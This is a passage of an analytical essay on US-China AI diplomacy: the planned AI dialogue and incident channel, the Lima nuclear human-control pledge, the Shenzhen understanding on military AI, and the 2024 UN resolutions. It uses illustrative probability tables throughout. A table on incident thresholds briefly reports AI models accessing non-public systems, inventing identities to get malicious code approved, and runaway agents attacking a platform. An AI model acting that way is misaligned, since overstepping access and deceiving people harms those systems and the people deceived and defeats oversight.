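A Chinese list looked rather different. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, had spoken to someone involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side. That person explained that time had been very short in September, so the two sides planned to move on to specific problems in November. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* suggested three subjects:

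- a shared classification of AI risks, including what counts as a severe loss of control;
- rules for reporting incidents;
- a wider discussion of AI governance in which China takes a full part and more countries have a voice.

Both lists include incidents. The American list adds testing before release, and the Chinese list adds something close to the global governance that Kratsios had ruled out. Two days after Bessent's speech, the China Daily editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) accused the United States of preaching AI cooperation while restricting high-tech exports. The Chinese delegation had made much the same complaint in Geneva.

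By late November, there was no public sign that the promised round had taken place. Bessent had said in September that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months. As of 17 November, the day before the Shenzhen summit opened, the governments had still announced no separate date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). AsiaOne's report of Bessent's interview after the summit mentions the understanding on military decisions but not a round of the dialogue. Gilad Abiri's opinion piece in Caixin on 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the next round as set for November.

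Officials may have met quietly on the sidelines. The White House could also count the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen as the "exchange" it had promised, since it never said who would take part. That conversation would less easily count as a "round", the more specific word used in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). If the governments did miss the date, an observer should not treat the delay as a refusal, because a Chinese spokesperson had said at the end of September that China was willing to continue exchanges through the dialogue, according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

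There is also no public evidence that the incident channel works yet. In mid-November, EconoTimes found no public information on who would staff it or what either side should do after receiving an alert. The 1963 hotline took about ten weeks to go from agreement to operation, so the channel isn't late by historical standards. But the hotline only had to connect two capitals, while the AI channel also needs people who can distinguish a malfunctioning model from a deliberate attack, and companies that will tell them quickly when something goes wrong.

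### What it costs to attend

A meeting costs a government something even if it promises nothing there. The table sets out the main costs for each type.

| What the government gives up | Restraint-preferring | Lead-preferring |
|---|---|---|
| Officials' time | A few days for a small team, plus preparation | The same |
| Standing with hawks at home | Some, and the criticism is hard to answer | Some, but tough measures elsewhere help to answer it |
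| Information | Whatever its delegation chooses to disclose | The same, though each disclosure may hurt more |
| The freedom to suspend talks in protest | Nothing, unless it promises to keep talking | The same |

Time is the least informative of these costs, because a treasury secretary's time is equally scarce in both types of government and Bessent was meeting He Lifeng about tariffs anyway.

Domestic criticism might even fall more heavily on a government that sincerely wants to limit its own AI laboratories, whereas a useful signal would be easier for that government to send. In November, Bessent told an audience in New York that the United States should have "no illusions" about its differences with China. After Shenzhen he insisted that American laboratories keep their lead. A government that wants the lead can say such things sincerely and protect itself from the charge of weakness,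 but one that hoped to limit its laboratories would find them more awkward to say, because it might later have to explain why it had changed course.

A lead-preferring government has more to lose from disclosing information than a restraint-preferring one. If it reveals how its best unreleased model performs, it helps its rival catch up. A restraint-preferring government takes a similar risk but cares less about staying ahead. In practice, this difference barely affects the decision to attend, because each delegation decides what to disclose, and a lead-preferring government can come, listen and read out a prepared statement.

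Governments sometimes suspend talks as a protest. China did this in July 2024, two months after the Geneva meeting, when it suspended separate arms control talks over American arms sales to Taiwan. A government that promised to continue the AI dialogue through such disputes would give up the option of suspending it in protest. Neither September text contains that promise, so for now the AI dialogue is one more set of talks that either government can suspend.

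### What a lead-preferring government gains

Against these small costs, a government that wants to win the AI race has at least three reasons to attend.

Talks can also teach a government about its rival. Officials hear which risks worry the other side, how well its experts understand them and which questions make its delegates uncomfortable. The choice of negotiator may also be informative. The Chinese Foreign Ministry sent the head of a regional department to Geneva, which is some evidence that it saw the meeting more as part of managing relations with the United States than as a technical exchange.

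Agreeing to talks can also make a government look responsible. ChinaTechNews.com noted that the September agreement came after weeks of calls from politicians and AI executives for stricter regulation. A dialogue let both presidents respond to public alarm without imposing any requirements on their own companies. If the other side slowed down because of the talks, a government that did not intend to slow down would benefit.

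Finally, a government that prefers to have a lead wants to avoid accidents. Christopher LaRoche warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, as summarized by EconoTimes, that one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack because the two have no shared criteria for when to notify each other or how to respond. Such a crisis could destroy the advantage the government was trying to build. As its models become more powerful, it should be more interested in having a way to tell the other country that one of them has escaped.

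A government that prefers restraint gains all of this too, along with a chance to explore limits, so both types of government should be almost equally likely to attend.

### What officials learn in the room

Several former American officials think talks can be useful even without agreements. At an event in San Francisco in July 2026, Jeannette Chu, formerly the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, defended the AI dialogue as a way to see where China was going and where it was succeeding or failing. She asked whether the United States wanted to lose the ability to understand Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". The former officials whom Chow cited thought the talks would help American national security even if they were only "for the sake of dialogue".

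Chu's argument for attending is a good one, but it makes attendance less revealing, because a government that wanted to win would have the same reasons to attend. If Chinese officials reason similarly, they will send a delegation whatever their government thinks of restraint. An observer who accepts her argument should therefore expect to learn almost nothing from the decision to attend, and to learn instead from what happens during the talks.

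Officials' statements in the talks also vary in value. Both governments want to prevent an AI agent from setting off a crisis, so each has some reason to be truthful about how such agents fail, but much less reason to be truthful about when it will train its next model. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, suggested starting with limited, nonsensitive technical information, though he warned that distrust could get in the way. This would be a sensible way to build working habits, but even a government that prefers a lead in AI could share such information without regret.

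Suppose an observer initially gives a 30% chance that a government prefers restraint. The probabilities below are illustrative.

| What the government does | Probability if restraint-preferring | Probability if lead-preferring | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees to hold talks | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.02 | 30% |
| Explains how it tests its models | 0.90 | 0.75 | 1.2 | 34% |
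| Shares dangerous test results from an unreleased model | 0.40 | 0.10 | 4 | 63% |

The exchange of testing practices on Bessent's agenda belongs in the middle row. A government that prefers to lead might willingly explain its methods, since it doesn't want its rival's models to go wrong. It would give up more by sharing the results, because the rival would learn what the next model could do. The receiver would need some way to check the results, since the sender could invent alarming ones to frighten it into slowing down.

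If an American delegation learned in this way that Chinese laboratories had no good test for agents that copy themselves, it would know more about China's capabilities but little more about its preferences. The United States might still change its policy, by helping China improve the test, preparing for an accident or trying to exploit the weakness. China would learn something about American preferences from that choice.

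### Terms that would make the incident channel costlier

As announced, the channel allows each government to report an incident but doesn't require it to. A government can use it when a report would calm the other side and stay silent when reporting would be embarrassing. Yuyuan Tantian objected to leaving the arrangement as a verbal promise. It wanted rules specifying which incidents to report, how quickly to report them, what information to include, and what happens if a government fails to comply.

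The first issue is which incidents should be reported. At the talks before the September summit, the United States proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security. Yuyuan Tantian wrote more broadly of models that escape or go out of control. Three incidents involving American companies' models, all public by September 2026, show how much the choice of threshold could matter. The judgments in the table are rough because neither government has published a definition.

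| Incident | Reportable if it must threaten national security? | Reportable if a model escapes control? |
|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service | Probably not | Yes |
| An Anthropic model invented identities and contacted real people to get malicious code approved | Probably not | Probably |
| Runaway agents, for which Bessent blamed OpenAI's management, attacked the AI platform Hugging Face | Possibly | Yes |

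Judging by this record, the broader threshold would have required the United States to do the reporting. Because the rule would burden the United States more for now, a Chinese request for it is weak evidence that China prefers restraint. American acceptance would be better evidence of such a preference in the United States. The comparison may be misleading, though, since Chinese companies could have had similar failures that were never made public. Reporting an incident that is already in the newspapers is also a cheap signal. Accepting a duty to report becomes a costly signal when the duty covers failures that the government could otherwise keep secret, especially failures of models the rival does not know exist.

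A short deadline would make the signal costlier. A government with thirty days to report can first repair the fault, remove sensitive details and decide how to present what happened. With only 24 hours, it must report before it understands the cause, and it may have to admit that the model exists, which would most hurt a government with a secret lead. Short deadlines would also produce false alarms, so the two sides would need to agree that an early report would not count as an admission of fault.

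A duty to notify matters only if a government expects to lose more by hiding an incident than it gains. Suppose that hiding an incident is worth 3 to a government that prefers restraint and 10 to one that prefers a lead, because the latter also wants to conceal the model involved. The expected loss from hiding must then exceed 3 to give the first government a reason to report, and 10 to give the second one.

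| Chance of discovery | Penalty | Expected loss from hiding | Restraint-preferring | Lead-preferring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15 | 0.75 | Hides | Hides |
| 40% | 15 | 6 | Reports | Hides |
| 40% | 30 | 12 | Reports | Reports |

With a 5% chance of discovery, even a government that prefers restraint hides its accidents. In the second case, honest reporting distinguishes that government from one that doesn't prefer restraint, at least when the other side can later confirm what happened. In the third, the penalty is large enough to make both report. Negotiators who care about safety should prefer this third arrangement because the channel then prevents the most misunderstandings, even though a report no longer shows what the government wants.

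The September texts specify no penalty, and discovery would be hard because many AI incidents leave no trace outside the laboratory. Inspectors, protected whistleblowers or a duty to preserve computer logs would raise the chance of discovery. Reporting smaller incidents would too, because a government that reported none for years would start to look suspicious. The two sides could also promise to keep the channel open during disputes over Taiwan or trade, which would require each to give up a familiar form of protest.

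The United States and China already accept a similar duty for nuclear power. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, governments agreed on a convention that requires them to give prompt notice of accidents that could spread significant radiation across borders. Both countries joined it and kept their reactors. A strict rule for AI incidents would likewise let developers build ever more powerful models, as long as they reported their failures.

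Abiri argued in Caixin that incident reporting helps only after something has gone wrong, so he wanted the two governments to discuss next what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Agreeing to exchange testing methods would still leave each government free to release whatever it liked. A government that wanted the lead in AI would have much more reason to refuse a requirement that models pass an agreed test before release, because the test could delay a product that a company was ready to sell.

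## The Lima pledge on human control of nuclear decisions

The agreements to hold talks obliged the two governments only to meet. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi endorsed a rule about conduct, affirming, in the words of the White House readout, "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The pledge sounds like a serious limit on AI because no decision a government makes is graver.

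A promise reveals little about a government's aims if the government would have acted the same way without it. If neither the United States nor China ever meant to let a machine decide on nuclear war, both could make the Lima pledge without giving anything up, whatever they wanted from frontier AI.

### One sentence in two readouts

Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* (2024), a newsletter post on Chinese policy, printed the two governments' accounts together. Their sentences on nuclear weapons are nearly identical, except that the presidents "stressed" the need for human control in China's English version and "affirmed" it in the American one. In the Chinese-language report by Han and Yang of Xinhua, the pledge is the last clause of a long sentence on AI governance, and its verb means "should maintain". Both governments were therefore describing human control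 as already in place, since "maintain" implies that something exists.

The accounts differ more in the surrounding text.

| Point on AI | White House readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes |
| International cooperation and AI for good | Yes | Yes |
| Addressing the risks of AI systems and improving AI safety | Yes | No |
| Developing military AI prudently and responsibly | Yes | No |

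The omissions may mean little, since neither government includes everything the other would like in its readout. But an observer can safely treat only the points in both readouts as common ground, and the general statement about prudence in military AI does not appear in both.

At a briefing in Lima, a reporter asked Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, how imminent the threat was. According to the White House transcript, Sullivan replied that he was not suggesting anyone was "imminently going to hand over the control of nuclear weapons" to AI. He saw a longer-term danger if two nuclear powers with advanced AI could not agree on anything in either field. "You need to start somewhere," he said. This is a reasonable defence of the pledge as a foundation for later work, even if the pledge changed nobody's plans.

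### What "the decision to use" leaves out

A leader's decision to use nuclear weapons is the only step that the Lima wording clearly covers, and it comes late in the process. Before it, sensors detect a possible attack, analysts judge whether it is real, and advisers present options with their targets. If the leader gives an order, others have to transmit it and crews have to carry it out.

A incident in September 1983 shows why the earlier steps matter. A Soviet early-warning satellite reported five incoming American missiles, but the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning false and reported a malfunction. If an AI system had been doing Petrov's job and had passed the warning on as genuine, Soviet leaders would still have decided whether to retaliate, so the arrangement would have complied with the Lima pledge. But they would have had only minutes to decide, and they would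 have been relying on a false warning.

Three weeks before Lima, the United States had adopted a broader rule for itself in a framework on AI in national security. *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (Liang, 2024) reported that the framework forbade government agencies to use AI to remove a human "in the loop" for actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Agencies could seek waivers from some of the framework's other requirements, but not from this one. The table compares the two texts, but only roughly, because neither government has published an interpretation of the Lima sentence.

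| Step | What an AI system might do | Ruled out by the Lima wording? | Ruled out by the 2024 US framework? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Report an attack with no analyst checking it | No | Yes |
| Target selection | Choose the targets in the president's options unchecked | Unclear | Yes |
| Decision support | Recommend a strike that a human then approves or rejects | No | No |
| The order | Order a strike on its own | Yes | Yes |
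| Transmission and launch | Pass on and execute a president's order with no human crew | Unclear | Yes |
| Ending the war | Decide when to stop firing | Unclear | Yes |

Decision support is the widest gap, because even the stricter American rule permits it as long as a human remains involved. Armed forces are also adopting AI fastest in this area. *Could military AI use be on the agenda* (Wang, 2026) reports that the US military used AI more extensively against Iran than in any previous war. One of the systems, Palantir's Maven, gathered data from many sources and recommended possible operations. If a similar system recommended nuclear options, a president could approve one within seconds and still comply with the Lima pledge. The president's actual control would depend on the time available, whether advisers could examine the evidence behind the recommendation, and whether anyone felt able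 to overrule it.

The pledge also does not specify which human must be in control. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter in case an attack killed its leaders. If the leaders had activated it beforehand, a few officers in a bunker could launch the retaliation once sensors detected nuclear explosions and contact with the high command was lost. Humans would still have made that decision, but not the ones most people think of when they hear "human control".

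### What the promise cost each government

The rule Biden accepted in Lima was narrower than the one his government already followed. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human in the loop for informing and executing nuclear decisions, and the United States, Britain and France made a similar joint commitment that summer.

China publishes much less about how it would make a nuclear decision. But its nuclear forces answer to the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, and the Communist Party has always insisted on controlling the armed forces. A leader who let software launch nuclear weapons would give up his most important power. He would have strong reason to keep it whether he wanted to win the AI race or call it off.

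The cost of keeping a promise can be written as

*c* = *p* × *v*,

where *p* is the chance that the government will ever want to do what the promise forbids, and *v* is what it would then lose by holding back. The table applies this to the Lima pledge and to a hypothetical one-year limit on training more powerful models. It supposes that making either promise is worth 10 to a government. All the figures are illustrative.

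| Promise | Type of government | *p* | *v* | Cost | Promises? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans decide on nuclear use | Restraint-preferring | 1% | 50 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Humans decide on nuclear use | Lead-preferring | 2% | 50 | 1 | Yes |
| One-year training limit | Restraint-preferring | 50% | 10 | 5 | Yes |
| One-year training limit | Lead-preferring | 95% | 20 | 19 | No |

A government that gave up the option of automated launch and later wanted it could lose a great deal, so *v* is high in the first two rows. But *p* is so small for both types that either would make the promise. I gave the lead-preferring government a slightly higher *p* because it may trust automation more.

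The Soviet Perimeter system shows that a state that fears losing its leaders in a first strike can be tempted to automate nuclear launch decisions. China has a smaller arsenal than the United States, so it perhaps has more reason to fear such a strike and may have given up more by making the pledge. But that fear depends on how well its weapons and leaders would survive an attack, and has little to do with whether China would accept limits on frontier AI.

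The actual cost was probably lower than these figures suggest, because a government could break the promise undetected. Outsiders can't see the software in a command bunker, and the presidents didn't agree on any inspections or penalties. Biden also had only about nine weeks left in office. Sullivan answered "No, obviously not" when asked whether he had any assurance that Trump would carry out the agreement on AI.

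### What Beijing had refused before

The best argument that the pledge was informative is that it departed from China's earlier behavior. Beijing had never joined Washington in such a statement, and MPR News' *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) described it as the first time China had made one at all. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, thought the American readout largely mirrored the one from Woodside and called the nuclear line its one notable development. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* reported that the agreement followed months of Chinese resistance to nuclear arms talks. Such reluctance can indicate that a government is giving something up when it agrees.

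In July 2024, four months before the Lima pledge, China suspended its arms control talks with the United States in protest over Taiwan. The talks had consisted of one meeting, in November 2023. In September 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a "blueprint for action" on military AI at a conference in Seoul. China sent a delegation but did not endorse the text.

In Lima, a reporter reminded Sullivan of the Seoul refusal and asked whether Beijing's position had changed. Sullivan said he could not speak for China's decision-making. He added only that the two sides now had an agreement they did not have at Woodside.

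Beijing's position may not have changed much, because the Seoul blueprint went further than the Lima pledge. Its nuclear passage called for human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use, almost the same formula as in the American framework. A government could reject that formula because it wanted AI in its early-warning system, and still promise in Lima that a human would make the final decision. Beijing could also have objected to the blueprint's many other provisions on military AI, or to its origin in a process started by two American allies, the Netherlands and South Korea. United Nations votes on AI in nuclear command are a better test of Beijing's views than the Lima sentence, because they deal with the subject more broadly.

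If China gave anything up in Lima, it was most likely bargaining leverage. Washington wanted to discuss nuclear risks, and Beijing had been refusing such talks in protest over Taiwan. Agreeing to even one sentence on nuclear weapons weakened that protest slightly. Xi seems to have received little in return. He used the same meeting to attack American export controls, and Sullivan said afterwards that the administration would urge its successor to keep them.

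The timing is hard to interpret. A concession to a departing president commits Beijing to little, since his successor may ignore it. But Beijing had no strong reason to do Biden a favour, so it may have valued the statement for its own sake or wanted it on record before Trump took office.

Suppose Beijing was reluctant and the pledge is real evidence about its nuclear plans. Suppose also that 95% of governments that prefer restraint on frontier AI, and 90% of those that prefer a lead, firmly intend to keep humans in charge of nuclear use, while the rest want to keep automation as an option. A government with the firm intention makes the pledge with probability 0.5, since it may refuse over a dispute such as Taiwan. One that wants the option makes it with probability 0.2. An observer who starts with a 30% belief that China prefers restraint should then update as follows.

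| Question about China | Belief before | Likelihood ratio | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it firmly intend to keep humans in charge of nuclear use? | 91.5% | 2.5 | 96.4% |
| Does it prefer restraint on frontier AI? | 30% | 1.03 | 31% |

The pledge removes more than half of the observer's doubt about nuclear automation but almost none of the doubt about frontier AI. The two types of government have such similar intentions about nuclear launch that learning them hardly helps the observer tell one type of government from the other.

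### A rule that slows no laboratory

Even if both countries fully complied with the Lima pledge, they could still train frontier models of any size, release them without testing and use them in drones, cyberattacks and intelligence work. The pledge fails the test of relevance, as a costly trade concession does, because it requires nothing that the two types of government value differently.

The Biden administration's policy shows that a government can easily keep humans in control of nuclear decisions while racing its rivals on AI. The memorandum that accompanied its nuclear rule was meant to speed up the adoption of AI. When Sullivan introduced it, he said the United States had to deploy AI for national security faster than its rivals. He argued that making systems secure and trustworthy "will actually enable us to move faster, not slow us down". A government that wants the lead can sincerely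 believe this, and the belief gives it a reason of its own to keep AI away from the launch order, since an accident there could end the race by starting a nuclear war.

Nuclear diplomacy can also produce real news that has no bearing on frontier AI. When Xi, Trump and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Xi repeated China's call for the eventual abolition of nuclear weapons. He did not repeat its traditional condition that the United States and Russia must first make deep cuts, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). If China dropped that condition, an observer would learn more about its nuclear policy than from the Lima sentence, but it is not clear that China has done so. Trump told Fox News that same morning that the Chinese would stop building nuclear weapons only if the United States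 gave up 2,000 of its own.

Xi's omission, whatever it meant, concerned warheads. He and Trump differed more sharply on AI the same day, as the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) shows. Like Kratsios's objection to global governance, Trump's position would still allow a limit agreed with China alone, but it means that an American president can favour human involvement in military decisions while opposing international rules for AI itself.

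### Whether American law keeps the rule

A government can strengthen a promise about its own conduct by writing it into domestic rules that are hard to undo. The American framework of October 2024 was more precise than the Lima pledge, but it was an executive document that the next president could replace.

Congress then put part of the rule into law. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2025, which Biden signed five weeks after Lima, makes it American policy that AI should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards. These include checking that communications from commanders are genuine, and requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision on nuclear use. The Act covers the execution of a decision better than the information behind it, so an AI system that misreads a radar signal might fall outside it. It is also only a statement of policy and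 carries no penalty. A tougher bill, proposed in 2023 by Senator Edward Markey, Representative Ted Lieu and others, did not pass. It would have denied federal money to any system able to launch a nuclear weapon, or select targets for one, without meaningful human control.

In June 2026, Trump signed a new memorandum on AI in national security. It "rescinds and replaces" the Biden memorandum that had called for the framework, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*. The fact sheet says AI systems will be "robust, steerable, controllable" and have a clear chain of accountability, but it does not mention nuclear weapons. The framework's ban may have lapsed, or the administration may have kept it in another document.

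| Source of the rule | What humans must control | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Framework of October 2024 | Actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions | A president |
| Lima pledge, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Either president |
| Defense authorization act, December 2024 | Carrying out a president's nuclear decision | Congress |
| Memorandum of June 2026 | Not specified for nuclear weapons in the fact sheet | A president |

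The Act therefore keeps part of the rule, and a presidential memorandum cannot repeal it. The fate of the broader ban is less certain. Silence in a fact sheet is much weaker evidence than a refusal, and it does not show that the administration wants to automate nuclear decisions. But a Chinese official could fairly point out that Washington replaced the memorandum behind its strictest promise within two years, without stating in the fact sheet whether the promise still stood.

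In the June memorandum, Trump also ordered the Secretary of War (the defence secretary) to issue a new directive on autonomy in weapons. The existing directive, from 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The new one will apply to far more weapons than the nuclear rule does. Five months after Trump ordered it, his treasury secretary announced an understanding with China on autonomy in weapons.

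### The understanding that only one side announced

In a CNBC interview quoted by AsiaOne, Bessent described the Shenzhen understanding in more than one way. He first said that humans should always take part in "any military decisions" made by AI, then that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Later, he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

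These are different rules. Warships already carry guns that shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor would be too slow. A rule for "any military decisions" might forbid that, while a rule for launching a "major" operation would not. Under the narrowest version, a general could order an offensive and leave AI to choose every target in it. "Involved" is also weaker than the Lima pledge's "control", because a human who only watches might count as involved.

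China's published account does not help to choose between these versions. In the Xinhua report carried by Guangming Online, only Xi calls for human control, and his call applies to AI in general. Trump said that he and Xi had agreed AI guardrails were good, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). More than a week after the summit, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to the headline of Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

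China reported the Lima pledge in nearly the same words as the White House. Its silence this time makes it more likely that Xi spoke in general terms and that Bessent heard, or chose to announce, something firmer. But Beijing may also have preferred a short summary, or wanted to settle the wording before announcing anything.

This uncertainty weakens any signal the understanding might have carried. Suppose, generously, that China would agree to such a rule with probability 0.9 if it prefers restraint and 0.6 if it prefers a lead. If both governments published the agreement, the likelihood ratio would be 1.5, and an observer's belief that China prefers restraint would rise from 30% to 39%. Now suppose that only Bessent announces it, and that he would always announce a real agreement but would also announce one half the time when Xi had merely said something agreeable. The probability of an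 announcement is then 0.95 if China prefers restraint and 0.80 if it prefers a lead. The likelihood ratio falls to 1.19, and the observer's belief rises only to 34%.

A one-sided account also does little to constrain either government. If China later let AI direct a major operation on its own, Xi would not have to explain breaking his word, because his government never told anyone he had given it. If American officials complained, Chinese officials could reply that Washington had misunderstood. Bessent's statement puts slightly more pressure on the United States, but he runs the Treasury and has no authority over weapons.

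The United States and China could have put a commitment on human control in writing on the day of the Trump–Xi meeting, when they issued a joint declaration with Russia. China published it as Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), and the United States as the White House's *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). The four points of the Chinese text concern reform of the United Nations, supplies of refined petroleum products, the International Criminal Court and nuclear weapons. The nuclear point repeats Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 statement that a nuclear war cannot be won, and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The text does not mention AI or human control.

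The fourth point does not mention human control, though a line on it would have fitted easily and the United States and China had already agreed on one in Lima. Russia may have objected, so the omission is not good evidence that either of the others has changed its mind. The line would not have bound anyone, since Putin acknowledged after the summit that nobody would have to comply with the declaration. But a shared sentence would have settled what the three governments had agreed to, which Bessent's interview did not. The new American directive on autonomous weapons will better show what Washington thinks it promised, particularly if it defines a "major" operation and requires a human to approve one.

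## The United Nations resolutions on AI

In 2024, the United States and China each led a UN resolution on AI and co-sponsored the other's. The UN General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, adopted both by consensus, meaning no member objected. If every government accepts a text regardless of its own aims, acceptance can't distinguish governments that want a lead in AI from those that would prefer restraint.

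Since then, the Assembly has voted on AI in warfare and in the command of nuclear weapons. Both countries have declined to support texts that most other states supported. Those refusals are more informative than the 2024 consensus, although they are mostly not about frontier AI.

### What a government does when it backs a resolution

The UN Charter lets the General Assembly bind its members on a few internal matters, such as the UN budget. On almost everything else, the Assembly can only make recommendations. A government can ignore a resolution on AI without breaking any law or facing a penalty. Many governments nevertheless worry that repeated recommendations will become expectations, or eventually customary law, the rules that bind states because most states follow them and regard them as binding.

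A government can support a resolution in several ways.

| Act | What the delegation does | What others can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Leading | Drafts the text, negotiates it and introduces it | The government wants this text |
| Co-sponsoring | Adds its name to the list of sponsors | It wants others to see its support |
| Joining consensus | Stays silent when the chair asks for objections | It does not object enough to say so |
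| Voting | Presses a button for yes, no or abstain | Its choice on the text as a whole |

Co-sponsoring a resolution takes very little effort. In the transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), the secretary of the Assembly's disarmament committee invited any remaining co-sponsors of a text on terrorism to press the speaker button, then read out three more names. The chair heard no objection and declared the text adopted.

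Governments often join a consensus or vote for a text and then take the floor to list what they dislike about it. Co-sponsors give up this option, because sponsors may not explain their votes on their own proposals, as the chair reminded delegates at the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). This makes co-sponsoring only a slightly more costly signal than staying silent, since an ambassador can still complain to reporters, as Fu Cong did when he attacked the proposed American investment rule on the day the Assembly adopted China's resolution.

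### The two texts of 2024

The American text is the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024) (resolution 78/265). The draft of 11 March listed 55 sponsors, including the United States but not China. Nearly 70 more states, including China, had joined by the time the General Assembly adopted it ten days later. The Chinese text, the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) (resolution 78/311), followed in July. "Capacity-building" means helping countries acquire the skills, equipment and institutions they need to use AI.

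| | Resolution 78/265 | Resolution 78/311 |
|---|---|---|
| Led by | United States | China |
| Sponsors | United States and 123 co-sponsors | More than 140 |
| Main purpose | Promote safe, secure and trustworthy AI for development | Help developing countries build and use AI |
| Main verbs addressed to states | Encourages, calls upon, urges | Encourages, calls upon |
| Military AI | Excluded | Excluded |
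| Limits on training frontier models | None | None |

Both resolutions also contain the stronger verb "resolves", but the Assembly uses it for broad aims such as bridging digital divides. It uses weaker verbs for particular policies and weakens them further with qualifications such as "where appropriate" and "in line with their national priorities".

The American text comes closest to restraint in a paragraph on human rights. It calls on states to "refrain from or cease the use of" AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law or that pose undue risks to human rights. Each government decides for itself whether its systems fall into that category. The paragraph also covers only the use of AI systems, so a laboratory could train a model of any size without breaching it.

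Another passage encourages states to support measures for identifying and testing risks before an AI system is used. This applies to frontier AI, but the passage sets no standard that a model must pass and does not call for delaying any release. It also calls for measures "that promote innovation". The resolution would not have slowed any developer, although the American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, told the Assembly when she introduced it that AI poses "existential, universal challenges", according to SC Magazine's *UN resolution on AI encourages measures against malicious use*.

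The United States gained a good deal from the resolution. It led the General Assembly's first resolution devoted to AI and got its preferred phrase, "safe, secure and trustworthy", into UN language. The Chinese resolution repeats the phrase and much of the American definition, but omits the words "privacy preserving". The American text also accepts that countries will regulate AI in different ways, which suited the US government because it did not want an international regulator.

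China's resolution shifted the focus towards development. It states that countries should enjoy "equal opportunities" in designing and using AI, and asks richer countries for training, joint research and technical help. China also gained prestige by leading so many developing countries. Xinhua's *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024) called the result a historic consensus, with over 140 countries "saying yes", but that figure refers to sponsors, and the Assembly adopted the text without a vote.

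China's delegates had argued in Geneva that the UN should be the main forum for governing AI, but the resolution supports a "central and coordinating role" for the UN only in international development cooperation, where it already had that role.

Backing the other side's text was somewhat awkward for each government. China endorsed several paragraphs on human rights and privacy, which critics of its surveillance can quote. The United States endorsed a call for more aid and for technology transfer to developing countries. But the resolution sets no amount of aid and calls for transfers only "on mutually agreed terms", so the owner of a technology can refuse. The only task with a deadline went to the UN Secretary-General, who had to report on developing countries' difficulties "within existing resources".

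China backed the American text in March, and the United States backed the Chinese one in July. This sequence suggests an exchange of favours, which is useful diplomacy but weak evidence about frontier AI.

### Did the Chinese wording cost Washington anything?

One paragraph of the Chinese resolution calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. At the time, the United States was restricting chip sales to China and had just proposed the investment rule that Fu attacked. US support for the paragraph might therefore look like a costly signal, since a reader could easily conclude that the United States had endorsed a criticism of its own policy.

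The United States could argue in several ways that its chip controls are consistent with the paragraph. The paragraph is addressed to "the international community" rather than any particular state. The resolution explicitly excludes the development and use of AI for military purposes, and the United States defends its chip controls largely on military grounds. American officials could also say that a business environment can be fair even if some companies are barred from buying some products.

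A more worrying phrase appears in the preamble, which gives the resolution's reasons. The Assembly notes with concern that "actions inconsistent with international law" could hinder AI development and cooperation. China may have had American restrictions in mind. The United States maintains that its restrictions are lawful, so it could accept the sentence and deny that it applied to them.

The formula for the Lima pledge multiplied *p*, the chance of wanting to do what the promise forbids, by *v*, the loss from holding back. But a government can also break its word, at a cost of *k*. It will choose the cheaper course, so the promise costs it

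*c* = *p* × min(*v*, *k*).

The Lima pledge was cheap because *p* was small. If we read the Chinese paragraph as a ban on chip controls, *p* is 1, because the United States was already imposing them. Suppose that lifting the controls would cost Washington 50, while keeping them would lead to a few speeches accusing it of hypocrisy, which would cost it 0.5. Washington would then keep the controls, and signing would cost it only 0.5. If a trade treaty contained the same words and allowed China to retaliate with tariffs that cost the United States 30, signing would cost 30.

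The United States' behaviour supports the lower figure. It did not withdraw the investment rule in exchange for the consensus, and it has since tightened its chip controls. Even a larger concession would have revealed little about American preferences on frontier AI, because a government that preferred restraint but distrusted China might value chip controls as much as one that wanted to lead.

### How scholars infer preferences from votes

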